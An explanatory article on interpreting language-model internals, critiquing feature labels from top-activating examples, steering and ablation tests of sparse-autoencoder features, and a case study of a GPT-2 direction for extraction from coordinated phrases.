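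Language models also score the labels. In a method Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023, a model uses the label to predict the unit's activation at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a simpler test. A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if the feature's peak activation per sentence is higher on average for the first five. This test is easy to pass, since an average of 0.3 against 0.2 is enough.

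### What the gate contributes

The gate makes this procedure easier because it leaves only one end to read, whereas both ends of a causal subspace need interpretation.

The gate also makes zero activation informative. The label "comparatives" predicts that the feature is positive on "taller" and zero on "the", "art" and "saw". Most of a label's predictions are zeros, and clear activation on the wrong kind of word counts against the label. A label for one end of a causal subspace makes no comparable prediction. A feature's zero on a word that fits its label is harder to interpret, because another feature may have absorbed the property.

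However, the gate does not make the top examples more trustworthy. It removes low values and leaves the order of the high ones unchanged, so the top twenty passages would be the same without it.

### What the top leaves out

A feature that is active on 0.4 per cent of tokens is active 40,000 times in a corpus of ten million tokens, so the top twenty examples are one in 2,000 of its activations. The invented feature below shows how the label can change as the researcher reads further down the ranked examples.

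| Strength | Typical tokens | Label after reading this far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | taller, older, cheaper | Adjectives in "-er" |
| 2.5 to 4 | better, worse | Comparative adjectives |
| 1 to 2.5 | more, less | Comparatives of any form |
| 0.5 to 1 | than, prefer, unlike | Words for comparing things |

The last row suggests a feature for the meaning of comparison, with the suffix as its clearest case. A linguist who read only the first row might instead conclude that the model treats the suffix separately from "more". Sampling from the whole activation range can also show that a label fits only the top-activating examples, as with Quirke and colleagues' feature for Python documentation.

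An obvious remedy is to take the same number of passages from each band of activation strength, but Liu and Deng cite a finding that more context can make the explainer's descriptions vaguer.

### Different corpora, different labels

The choice of corpus can completely change a label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this for neurons and random directions in BERT's last layer, comparing 624,712 sentences from four collections. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date, and in novels they described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase.

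Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-activating sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

The result for random directions is more worrying because it means that a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that the model uses that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the neighbours differ from one collection to the next.

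To look beyond the top examples, they also sorted each collection into five bands of activation and counted the words in each band. In a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23 to 30 per cent of word–neuron pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections, though chance would produce almost none. The words with the most trends include "can", "is", "are", "was" and "that". Frequent words give less noisy counts, which may partly explain this, but a grammatical trend would be easy to miss in ten sentences about songs.

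Corpus dependence also affects SAE features. In some autoencoders for Gemma-2, up to 29 per cent of features are "dead", meaning they are never active in the reference corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for a sample of these and activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream features, but only 9 per cent of the features from feed-forward blocks. In most successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the beginning-of-text marker. These prompts prove that a feature can be active, but because they are unusual, they do not show that it has a role in ordinary text.

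### Scores that overlook errors

A high score does not guarantee an accurate label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a sample of 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. All 300 scored at least 0.8, a level that only 0.6 per cent of the neurons reached. The neurons were active on 64 per cent of the words that fitted their labels, and only half of the words that activated them fitted the label. Within this group, labels with higher scores were no more accurate.

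One neuron had the label "the word 'most' and words related to comparison". It was active on "most people" but not on "the most talented artist". Only the latter makes a comparison, so this is the reverse of what we would expect from the second half of the label. Two examples are too few to show what the neuron responds to, but a linguist would want to test whether it responds to "most" as a quantifier.

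The score misses such errors because it uses only five strongly activating passages and five random ones. Suppose a feature is active only on questions but is labelled "questions and clefts". The mistake shows up only if a cleft is among the random passages. Clefts made up 20 of the 16,622 web sentences that Boguraev and colleagues counted, so five random sentences would include one about 0.6 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by generating examples from the label.

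They then used interchange interventions to test whether the labels identify neurons that affect the output, on tasks such as completing "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also". For every concept except numbers, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activity most closely followed the relevant words had a much larger effect, so choosing by label missed neurons that carried the information. Neurons are often polysemantic, so this result doesn't transfer directly to SAE features.

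### Describing features by their outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues made a similar comparison on thousands of SAE features from three models. For the output test, they amplified a feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge model tried to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the feature's label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

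Two proposed methods describe a feature by its output. The first treats the feature's decoder direction as an activation vector at the last layer and lists the tokens it would make most and least likely. The second amplifies the feature on 32 random snippets of text and lists the tokens whose scores change most. An explainer turns either list into a description.

Labels from top examples were generally better at predicting what activates a feature, while the output-based descriptions were better at identifying steered text, often by a wide margin. Combining all three methods worked better on both tests than any single method, except for a more elaborate input-based method for neurons. Inputs and outputs are both useful for interpreting one feature that is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war, since together they suggest expressions such as "trade war" and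 "bidding war".

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that few features have both a high input score and a high output score. The input score is the share of a feature's top-activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its decoder direction promotes most. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how likely the best-ranked of those 20 tokens becomes. In Gemma-2, features in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores but near-zero output scores, while features in the last third tend to show the opposite.

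One feature in an early layer is active on "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". A feature in a later layer has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent text about hair. Some features have high input and output scores, including one that is active on forms of "have". Steering with it inserted "been", which often follows "have", so the label "forms of 'have'" would be misleading for the output, even though it accurately describes the input.

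Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores improves steering two- to threefold relative to earlier results in the AxBench benchmark. The benefit of selection alone is smaller. Compared with their own unfiltered features, the benchmark score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Prompting the model instead scored about 1.07 at both layers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing features by activation statistics alone is not the best way to steer.

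Output-based descriptions depend on the model's vocabulary, so they are poorly suited to features that represent properties like position in a sentence. They can also miss features in early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng found almost no early features whose decoder directions promote a coherent group of tokens, although many early encoders clearly respond to particular words.

Grammatical features are also hard to name from the outputs they promote. A feature that helps the model track a gap might promote a full stop over "him", as in the earlier filler-gap examples. A description based on that output would be "sentence-final punctuation", which does not mention gaps. Amplifying a feature may also produce an effect that the feature does not have in ordinary processing, as happens with a grammatical-number feature that Solinsky and Pakhomov studied.

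### One label at several steering strengths

Researchers who check a label by steering often try only one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this tests one cell of a grid. The columns are steering strengths, and the rows are what the researcher adds to the activation vector: one feature, several features together, or a random direction that disturbs the vector by the same amount.

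Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba. Its top examples came from the model's answers to questions such as "what fascinates you?" and often began with a statement that the model has no personal thoughts or emotions, so the feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen multiplied the feature's decoder direction by a coefficient between −1,000 and 1,000 and added the result at every token, where the average vector had a length of about 1,577. They collected 96 answers per coefficient to questions such as "Are you sentient?"

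| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged as broken | Word variety, relative to no steering | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| 500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

The disclaimers became much rarer at a coefficient of 500, although a positive coefficient should at least preserve them if the label describes the feature's effect. At 500 the model wrote in a contemplative voice, with phrases such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". At 1,000 the text in this voice became repetitive.

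The standard check for broken text looks for very short answers, immediate word repetitions and long runs of one character, and it flagged nothing at 500. But only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, meaning they repeated no five-word sequence and had a reasonably varied vocabulary. Most of the others repeated phrases. The change of voice is clear, but on Qwen only a minority of answers are fully coherent.

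A feature with a label about humans creating art increased philosophical vocabulary fairly steadily as the coefficient rose. Another feature, for metaphysical questions, seemed to reverse its effect at a coefficient of 1,000, but 88.9 per cent of the texts produced at that coefficient were word loops or nonsense.

The replication on Gemma-2-2B is cleaner. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer plus human-comparison" and collected 36 answers per coefficient. At a coefficient of −200, every answer used a collective "we", compared with 5.6 per cent without steering. Word variety was almost unchanged, and 88.9 per cent of the answers were intact. However, 61.1 per cent also contained a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the new voice as a replacement for it.

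This result is also weaker evidence against the label than the Qwen result. Subtracting a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, and it did, from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent. The "we" is new, but it might be what remains when the model stops contrasting itself with humans. Subtraction can also push the vector below zero along the feature's direction, which no feature strength can represent, so the top examples could not have shown what happens there.

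When other language models relabelled the Qwen feature blind from its top examples, they described introspective reflection and did not mention disclaimers. That description fits the contemplative voice of the steered texts fairly well, so part of the mismatch may come from a poor first label. Two labellers given the steered texts independently wrote "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The mention of "any topic" is unsurprising because the steered texts, unlike the top examples, included recipes and car repairs.

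The random-direction control comes from a separate experiment, in which Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the disclaimer feature together with features for philosophy of mind and for wonder. Recipes then kept their layout but filled up with invented codes and product names. This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activation vector about equally. Five other sets of three features produced no such texts. On Gemma, adding three features broke 58.3 per cent of the texts on unrelated tasks, while random directions of matching size broke 1.7 per cent. The damage depends on which directions are changed, not only on the size of the change. The control does not test whether the change of voice is specific to the disclaimer feature.

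Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do not estimate how common such changes are. They screened 50 Qwen features and found no further convincing case, but the screen was unlikely to find one because Qwen's texts were already repetitive at the steering strengths that change its voice. They had no human ratings of coherence, and two of their three autoencoders were trained on base models and then applied to chat models. They also took the top examples from their own collection of answers, so a broad corpus might have revealed the second voice without steering.

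### Removing features for single words

Removing a feature tests whether the feature, at its normal strength, contributes to the output, which amplification cannot show. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, did this for features tied to a single word, where the correct label is hardly in doubt. They selected features whose decoder direction resembles one token's embedding (the list of numbers with which the token enters the model) much more than any other token's. They set each feature to zero wherever it was active and measured the change in the token's logit, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

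In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one autoencoder family, removing a feature chosen for its resemblance to a token lowered that token's logit significantly more than removing other features of similar strength. Such features might affect the token's score simply because they resemble it, so Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison with control features that were equally close to a token embedding. The effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

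The average effects are modest. With one set of autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature lowered the token's logit by 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last. If all other logits stay the same, a drop of 0.26 reduces the token's odds by about 23 per cent. Across all models, the drop averaged 0.22 for function words and 0.06 for content nouns. Liu and Deng report median changes of 0.8 to 7.1 after removing features with a coherent set of promoted tokens, but they tested each feature on the prompt that activates it most. The two studies selected features differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that effects on the most activating prompts can be much larger than typical ones.

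"Necessary" is also a strong word for this result. The test measures the score of the feature's own word at positions where the feature is active. A word seldom follows itself, so the test gives little evidence about how the feature affects the word that actually comes next.

The outcome also depends on the autoencoder. Cho and colleagues checked whether a token's rank, read off at the same layer, stayed within about twice its original value after removing a feature. It did for 96 to 98 per cent of features in LlamaScope, a public set of autoencoders for Llama models, which suggests that other features made up for the loss. For the autoencoders on the two Gemma-2 models, it did for 62 to 71 per cent. These sets are for different language models, but comparisons within the Gemma models also found differences between autoencoder families. A causal test of one autoencoder's feature for a word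 therefore does not establish what another autoencoder's feature for the same word does.

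## Coordination islands: a graded subspace read from both ends

Researchers can also interpret a causal subspace by reading corpus examples, but they have to label two ends instead of one. Boguraev and Mahowald did this for a direction that changes how GPT-2 treats coordination islands. Before reading any corpus text, they compared language models with human ratings, tested whether coordinated phrases use the ordinary filler-gap directions, and trained a new direction on phrases from both ends of the acceptability range.

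### Human ratings

The ratings come from *Islands Result from Clash of Functions*, by Fergus, Belluck and colleagues, who wrote 46 sentences with coordinated verb phrases, such as "She woke up and thought of a great solution". They turned each sentence into a question about the object of the second verb. Separate groups rated the sentences and the questions from 1 (completely unnatural) to 7 (perfectly natural). The study had 442 participants across all tasks, and about 20 people judged each item per task.

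A question gives prominence to the thing it asks about, while a logical conjunction presents two things as equally important. Fergus and colleagues propose that these functions clash unless the two verb phrases describe a single complex event, such as running to the store and buying apples. They measured whether each sentence described one event or two by asking people directly and by using a test based on negation. Speakers usually negate two separate facts with "or", as in "She doesn't like to drink gin or eat steak", but they can negate a single event with "and", as in "She didn't wake up and think of a great solution". The two measures correlated at 0.77, and both predicted the ratings of the questions better than those of the plain sentences.

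Questions also received higher ratings when people thought the second verb phrase expressed the main idea, and when the first verb had no object. In a final experiment, the same questions were rated higher after a negated context sentence, and higher still when that sentence had the queried word in capitals. Transitivity can't explain these gains because the questions did not change. The effect of the capitals is better supported than the effect of adding context, because the ratings without context came from an earlier task and almost any prior mention of the event might have made the question sound more natural.

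The follow-up study by Fergus and Goldberg, in *Combined Constructions Must be Compatible*, used 96 sentences and 615 participants. Plain sentences received an average rating of 6.45, while questions averaged 3.66 and ranged from 1.67 to 6.33. Having no object after the first verb raised the ratings of questions by 1.33 points more than those of plain sentences. The corresponding effect was 0.41 points for an increase of one standard deviation in how often people saw a sentence as describing a single event. Because the 1.33 figure is a difference between two groups, it has to be converted to the same scale for a fair comparison, which gives about 0.64 points per standard deviation.

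The single-event effect fell to 0.32 points after Fergus and Goldberg controlled for transitivity and for the frequency of the first verb phrase, but it remained significant. An alternative analysis that treated the ratings as ordered categories found only a marginal effect for this measure. Transitivity therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the variation between coordinated phrases when people judge them. We can't assume the same is true of a language model.

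### The wh-licensing score

Boguraev and Mahowald converted the questions into embedded ones, so that "What did she bake cookies and win?" became "I know what she baked cookies and won". The minimal-pair partner has "that" in place of "what". They kept only "what" questions that end at the gap, since a model that reads from left to right cannot take later words into account. This left 33 of the 46 phrases. They varied the opening words and the subject to produce hundreds of sentences for each phrase. The human ratings are of the direct questions, but they expect the conversion to make little difference.

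The wh-licensing score measures how much "what" changes a model's expectation of a gap. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the next token:

| Sentence so far | Full stop (gap) | "the" (no gap) |
|---|---|---|
| I know what she looked down and saw | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| I know that she looked down and saw | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The surprisal of a token is −log *p*, so improbable tokens have a high surprisal. With natural logarithms, the surprisal of "the" is 3.91 after the "what" sentence and 1.20 after the "that" sentence, a difference of 2.71. For the full stop, the values are 1.61 and 4.61, a difference of −3.00. The score is the first difference minus the second, 2.71 − (−3.00) = 5.71. The probabilities here are invented, but the score is realistic, since the average for this phrase is 6.75 in GPT-2 and 5.68 in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

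The full stop is ten times as likely as "the" in the first sentence and a thirtieth as likely in the second, so "what" multiplies the odds of a gap by 300, and log 300 is again 5.7. A score near zero means the model makes about the same prediction after "what" as after "that". Comparing the two sentences also removes the effect of the verb itself. "Read", for example, can end a sentence without an object, which raises the probability of a full stop in both versions.

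Boguraev and Mahowald calculated each phrase's average score over 400 pairs in 25 models with between 70 million and 9 billion parameters. The correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, so the ratings account for between 29 and 64 per cent of the variation in the scores. For the experiments on activation vectors, they chose GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b, three small models whose scores agreed well with the human ratings.

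### Ordinary filler-gap directions in coordinated phrases

A low score could mean that the ordinary link between filler and gap is blocked, or that the model handles coordinated phrases in some other way. To distinguish these possibilities, Boguraev and Mahowald trained DAS on simple pairs such as "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got". They applied the resulting directions to coordinated pairs such as "I saw what she went back and got" and "I saw that she went back and got". The method follows the earlier transfer experiments by Boguraev and colleagues, with coordinated phrases in place of other filler-gap constructions.

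They trained one-dimensional directions at three sites: the residual stream after each layer, the output of the attention heads and the values inside the feed-forward part. As a control, they trained a second direction on the same pairs with the labels swapped and subtracted its odds score. The directions had a strong effect on new simple sentences at all three sites. Attention had its main effect at earlier positions than the feed-forward part did, which suggests that attention brings in information about the filler and the feed-forward part then processes it. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction inside the feed-forward part can change the output through a normally inactive pathway, so the results at that site need more caution.

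Boguraev and Mahowald applied the directions to the coordinated phrases and found that the odds scores correlated strongly with the wh-licensing scores at every position. They conclude that the models process extraction from coordinated phrases through the ordinary filler-gap mechanism, and that unextractable phrases block this mechanism to different degrees.

Part of this correlation follows from how the two scores are defined. If a swap transferred everything that distinguishes the "what" sentence from the "that" sentence, the altered "that" sentence would lead to the same prediction as the "what" sentence, and the odds score would equal the wh-licensing score. For an unextractable phrase, the two sentences already lead to similar predictions, so a swap has little to transfer. A direction that always transferred half the difference would give a perfect correlation, whatever mechanism produced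 the difference. The better evidence for a shared mechanism is that directions from simple questions work on extractable phrases at all. It would also be useful to measure the odds score as a share of the wh-licensing score, which should be similar in simple and coordinated sentences if the mechanism is the same.

The conclusion is compatible with a proposal about English. In *On the Grammar of Extraction and Coordination*, Chaves argues that a single mechanism links fillers to gaps in both coordinate and non-coordinate constructions, and that the restriction on coordination comes from other factors. The next step is to find out what blocks extraction from coordinate structures in the models.

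### A direction trained on sixteen phrases

Boguraev and Mahowald selected eight phrases that people and models both treated as extractable and eight that both treated as unextractable. All sixteen have the same structure but differ in their two verbs and in what follows the first verb.

| Phrase | Human rating | GPT-2 score | Pythia-410m score | Qwen2-0.5b score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
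| went home and got | 6.26 | 4.70 | 5.58 | 5.04 |
| came back and talked about | 6.17 | 5.17 | 5.29 | 5.89 |
| woke up and smelled | 6.16 | 5.76 | 5.85 | 7.13 |
| ran out and got | 5.89 | 2.99 | 5.48 | 4.69 |
| woke up and thought of | 5.79 | 6.35 | 6.86 | 7.06 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
| sat back and enjoyed | 5.00 | 5.99 | 4.28 | 3.80 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
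| called his boyfriend and painted | 2.28 | 0.25 | −0.65 | 0.01 |
| played soccer and planted | 2.22 | 0.95 | 1.80 | −0.57 |
| baked cookies and won | 2.16 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| ate candy and developed | 2.11 | −0.76 | 0.19 | 1.34 |
| read a magazine and enrolled in | 2.11 | 1.97 | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| loved painting and enrolled in | 2.00 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| picked strawberries and wrote | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

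Both sentences in a training pair now contain "what". The base might be "I saw what she baked cookies and won", after which the model should predict "the". The source might be "I saw what she looked down and saw", after which it should predict a full stop. DAS usually uses each sentence in a pair once as base and once as source, but here the unextractable sentence was always the base, because it has no grammatical continuation to serve as the target when the roles are reversed.

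The direction was therefore trained to make an unextractable phrase behave like an extractable one. Boguraev and Mahowald call it a causal drawbridge, which suggests that it works both ways, but they tested only whether it removes the block. The opposite swap would show whether the same direction can also create a block in "looked down and saw".

They trained each direction with five random seeds. For each seed, they trained on a different random selection of six phrases per class and tested on the other two. The directions worked on the held-out phrases. For GPT-2 at "and", in the residual stream after layer 6, the odds score was 5.03 higher than the control's, a factor of about 150 in the odds. However, each seed's test set had only two phrases per class, which allowed only four combinations. The test sentences also had the same frame as the training sentences, so this test is milder than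 Kumon and Yanaka's, in which DAS directions failed on new templates.

Interventions had some effect from the first verb onwards, although Boguraev and Mahowald had expected the block to appear mainly at the second verb, where it becomes clear whether extraction is possible. In Pythia and Qwen the effect was weak until the final position, but in GPT-2 it was strong from the word after the first verb. GPT-2 seems to rely more on the first verb phrase than the other two models.

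### Phrases between the extremes

A direction that captures the degree of blocking should also correctly place the other 17 phrases, which were not used in training. Boguraev and Mahowald ran 100 sentences for each of the 33 phrases through the models, averaged each phrase's coordinates, and correlated these averages with the wh-licensing scores, ignoring the sign. The correlations were high at most positions, and those with human ratings were also very strong. They take this as evidence that the direction represents the degree of blocking and not only the contrast in the training set.

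These correlations include the sixteen extreme phrases, which can produce a high value almost by themselves. Suppose the eight extractable phrases have a score and coordinate of 1 and the eight unextractable ones have −1 for both. The other 17 have scores spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and coordinates spread over the same range but unrelated to the scores. The correlation across all 33 phrases is still about 0.92. If the coordinates of the 17 are spread from −1 to 1 instead, it is about 0.82. The correlation would have to hold among those 17 alone to show that the direction orders the intermediate phrases.

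Among the eight extractable phrases in the table, human ratings and model scores correlate at about 0.67 in Pythia and 0.49 in Qwen, but only 0.09 in GPT-2. Eight phrases with similar ratings are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, GPT-2's agreement with people across the whole table comes almost entirely from the large gap between the two classes. This is another reason to look within groups, especially because GPT-2 is the model whose direction Boguraev and Mahowald interpret.

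An average for each phrase also doesn't show whether the individual sentences have intermediate coordinates or a mixture of high and low ones. At "and", intermediate coordinates seem more likely, because the sentences for one phrase differ only in their opening words and subject. The human averages are ambiguous in the same way, since a mean rating of 4 could come from twenty people who all chose 4, or from ten who chose 6 and ten who chose 2.

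### Projecting a corpus onto the direction

To find out what the direction represents, Boguraev and Mahowald used Project Gutenberg, a large collection of English texts. They chose GPT-2's direction at "and" after layer 6, where the intervention already has a strong effect even though the model has not yet processed the second verb.

They divided the corpus into chunks of eight tokens, the length of their test sentences, and selected 100,000 at random. GPT-2 processed each chunk separately. They then projected the activation vector at the next-to-last token of each chunk, the position of "and" in the test sentences, onto the direction. The token there could be any word or punctuation mark, not only "and".

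Each direction's sign is arbitrary and the scales may differ, so the coordinates from the five seeds could not be averaged directly. For each seed, Boguraev and Mahowald checked whether the phrases' coordinates rose or fell with their wh-licensing scores, and reversed the sign of all the seed's coordinates if they fell. They then converted the coordinates to z-scores by subtracting the seed's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

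For example, suppose a chunk has a coordinate of 7 for one seed, where the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.5. Its z-score is 2. For another seed, the coordinate is −30, the average is −10, and the standard deviation is 10. Coordinates for this seed fall as wh-licensing rises, so their sign is reversed. The coordinate becomes 30 and the average becomes 10, so the z-score is again 2. The chunk's final position is the average of its z-scores over all five seeds.

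Boguraev and Mahowald published the 75 chunks at each end, leaving out those whose measured token was blank space. The following examples come from both lists.

| End | Passage | Measured token |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable | he had crept up and stolen | and |
| Extractable | so that men look up and see | and |
| Extractable | we sat down to make | to |
| Extractable | I think we're in for a | for |
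| Extractable | what he had just heard | just |
| Unextractable | we offer you meat and bread | and |
| Unextractable | the groom's books and papers | and |
| Unextractable | I hab no wife nor child | nor |
| Unextractable | A broken chair, a stool or two | or |
| Unextractable | as pigs, fowl, dogs, cattle | comma |

Both lists contain many instances of "and". At the extractable end it tends to join verb phrases that belong to one event, and at the unextractable end it usually joins nouns. Boguraev and Mahowald found the other tokens especially informative. They say that "to" marks purpose, "for" introduces a consequence and "just" marks that one thing immediately precedes another. "Or", "nor" and the commas in lists have no such meaning.

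### The hypothesis about "and"

Boguraev and Mahowald use these lists to hypothesize that GPT-2 represents "and" differently in the two kinds of phrase. In unextractable phrases, "and" is a purely logical conjunction, which states that both parts are true. In extractable phrases, it resembles words such as "to", which relate one event to another. They regard the difference as a matter of degree and suggest testing the hypothesis in people with priming experiments. If the hypothesis is right, people should process "went out and got" more like "riding up to him" than like "drank whiskey and ate".

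Linguists have debated a similar distinction since Ross proposed that "went to the store and bought" derives from "went to the store to buy" and only looks like a coordination. Schmerling's *Apparent Counterexamples to the Coordinate Structure Constraint* showed that the two differ in meaning. If someone went to the store and bought whisky, they must have bought some, which isn't true if they only went to the store to buy it. The form with "and" also doesn't require that the second action was the purpose of the first. One can say "I came home and read" a magazine "even though I had intended to do the laundry", but "came home to read" would contradict the stated intention.

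Schmerling agreed with Ross that these sentences are not ordinary conjunctions. One argument is the negation pattern that Fergus and colleagues later turned into a measure. "I didn't go to the store and buy the whisky" keeps "and", whereas the version with "or" denies two separate facts. Another argument is that speakers change pitch and pause briefly before an ordinary "and" but not before this one. Written text seldom marks this difference, so a language model must learn it from the words.

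The order of the conjuncts can also affect meaning. Schmerling (1975), in *Asymmetric conjunction and rules of conversation*, pointed out that "Harry stood up and objected to the proposal" is not equivalent to "Harry objected to the proposal and stood up". Linguists call this use of "and" asymmetric. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that "and" has a single meaning, and that listeners infer the order of events because they assume speakers report events in the order they happened. Schmerling replied that this principle does not cover all the cases.

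An example from Bjorkman (2010) is also hard to explain by the order of telling alone. "The sniper shot him; he died" and "He died; the sniper shot him" can describe the same events, but the two orders differ in meaning when "and" replaces the semicolon. So "and" seems to contribute to the meaning, although many linguists still attribute the asymmetry to inference from context.

The linguist Andrew Kehler's account comes closest to the hypothesis from GPT-2. As Boguraev and Mahowald summarize it, extraction is possible when the events in the two verb phrases form a natural sequence or one causes the other, but not when they are merely parallel. The "and" passages from the corpus fit this division fairly well. Causation may not be enough, however. Schmerling notes that "Spiro told a little joke and infuriated Paul" does not allow extraction of "Paul", even when the joke is what infuriated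 him.

By layer 6, attention has brought information from earlier words into the activation vector at "and", so the vector would differ between "crept up and" and "meat and" even if "and" meant the same thing in both. A difference in the vector therefore does not by itself favour two meanings over one meaning plus inference. Boguraev and Mahowald attribute the difference to the lexical meaning of "and", but the direction could equally represent the context that leads a reader to infer a sequence.

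### Two ends and a chosen contrast

Boguraev and Mahowald compare their corpus reading to interpreting SAE features from top-activating examples. Both methods could give a misleading impression of the data because they rely on a small selection of it. The 150 published chunks are only 0.15 per cent of the sample.

Unlike an SAE feature, a causal subspace has no meaningful zero. When its values are converted to z-scores, zero is the corpus average, so it would shift if the corpus contained more recipes or adventure stories.

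Reading both ends of the direction is useful because we can compare them. A reader who saw only "look up and see" might label the direction "and", but "meat and bread" at the other end rules this out. However, the descriptions of the two ends need not be opposites. "Relational" and "purely conjunctive" sound like an equipollent opposition, in which each side has its own property, but any direction whose extremes both look coherent would give us two positive descriptions of this kind.

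The researcher also chooses the contrast before reading any passages. An autoencoder might have no feature for extractability, or might divide it among many features, whereas DAS is trained to find the labeled contrast. Researchers can therefore use DAS to study a distinction as specific as extraction from coordinated phrases. But because the ends are already labeled "extractable" and "unextractable" when the reading begins, a reader may notice passages that match linguistic theories of extraction and overlook others.

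It would help to have annotators describe the lists without knowing which direction they come from, and to use lists from a random direction as a baseline, as in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Boguraev and Mahowald report neither test and describe their analysis as qualitative and noisy. Their direction has a strong causal effect, which a random one would not, but that effect does not show that they have correctly described what the direction represents.

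### The words before "and"

Some passages in the full lists fit the hypothesis poorly. Five of the first six at the extractable end are pairs of adverbs: "back and forth" twice, "in and out", "to and fro" and "up and down". "Far and wide" and "round and round" appear further down. None of these pairs join verb phrases or express purpose or cause. The "and" in them does not relate one event to another, although pacing back and forth could be called a single event, which would suit the account of Fergus and colleagues. The same end also has four copyright notices with dates such as "26Jan50". These may be noise, although averaging over five seeds makes an accident of one seed less likely.

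The phrase "my breast and yelled" is at the unextractable end. It presumably comes from a sentence about someone beating their breast and yelling, which is a natural sequence of two actions. Under the hypothesis, it should be at the extractable end with "they all sat down and waited".

These cases are easier to understand in light of what GPT-2 had processed at the measured token. GPT-2 attends only to the current and earlier tokens, so the last word of each passage could not affect the passage's position. The model had processed "crept up and" but not "stolen", and "my breast and" but not "yelled". A reader of the whole passage knows whether "and" joins verbs or nouns, but the model could only predict this from the earlier words. "My breast and" looks like the start of a list of nouns, and "walking back and" could have continued with a verb.

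A simpler description therefore fits both the typical and the exceptional passages. At the extractable end, the measured token often follows a short adverb such as "up", "down" or "back", or a verb without an object, while at the unextractable end it follows a noun. This also covers many of the other tokens. "To" marks purpose in "reached down to catch" and direction in "came riding up to him", but it follows a short adverb in both. "For" follows "in" in "in for a", which does not express a consequence. "Or", "nor" and the commas mostly follow nouns. The description does not explain the copyright notices.

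The training phrases contain the same pattern. In seven of the eight extractable phrases, the word before "and" is an adverb such as "down", "home" or "up". The exception, "drove to the market", has a noun there, but the verb has no object. In all eight unextractable phrases, the word before "and" is a noun, the object of the first verb. DAS could therefore have met its training objective at "and" by finding a direction that encodes whether the first verb has an object, or whether the next word is likely to be a noun, if later layers use this information to predict the gap.

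A test by Boguraev and Mahowald points to the same conclusion. They trained a simple classifier to separate the two classes using GloVe vectors, an older kind of word embedding that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. They trained it on 15 of the 16 phrases at a time and tested it on the remaining one. It classified 12 of the 16 phrases correctly from the first verb alone, and all 16 from the average vector of the whole first verb phrase. The classifier had no information about "and", the second verb or the relation between the events. Boguraev and Mahowald suggest that the first verbs in extractable phrases are less transitive and have lighter meanings, and they do not rule out that the direction represents such a surface property.

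The direction may still capture something real about English, because whether the first verb has an object also strongly predicts which sentences people find acceptable. But the hypothesis about "and" is more specific, and testing it requires phrases in which transitivity doesn't predict extractability. Schmerling provides suitable examples.

| First verb phrase | Extraction possible | Extraction blocked |
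|---|---|---|
| No object | went to the store and bought | is smart and speaks (five languages) |
| With an object | took an axe and whacked | told a little joke and infuriated |

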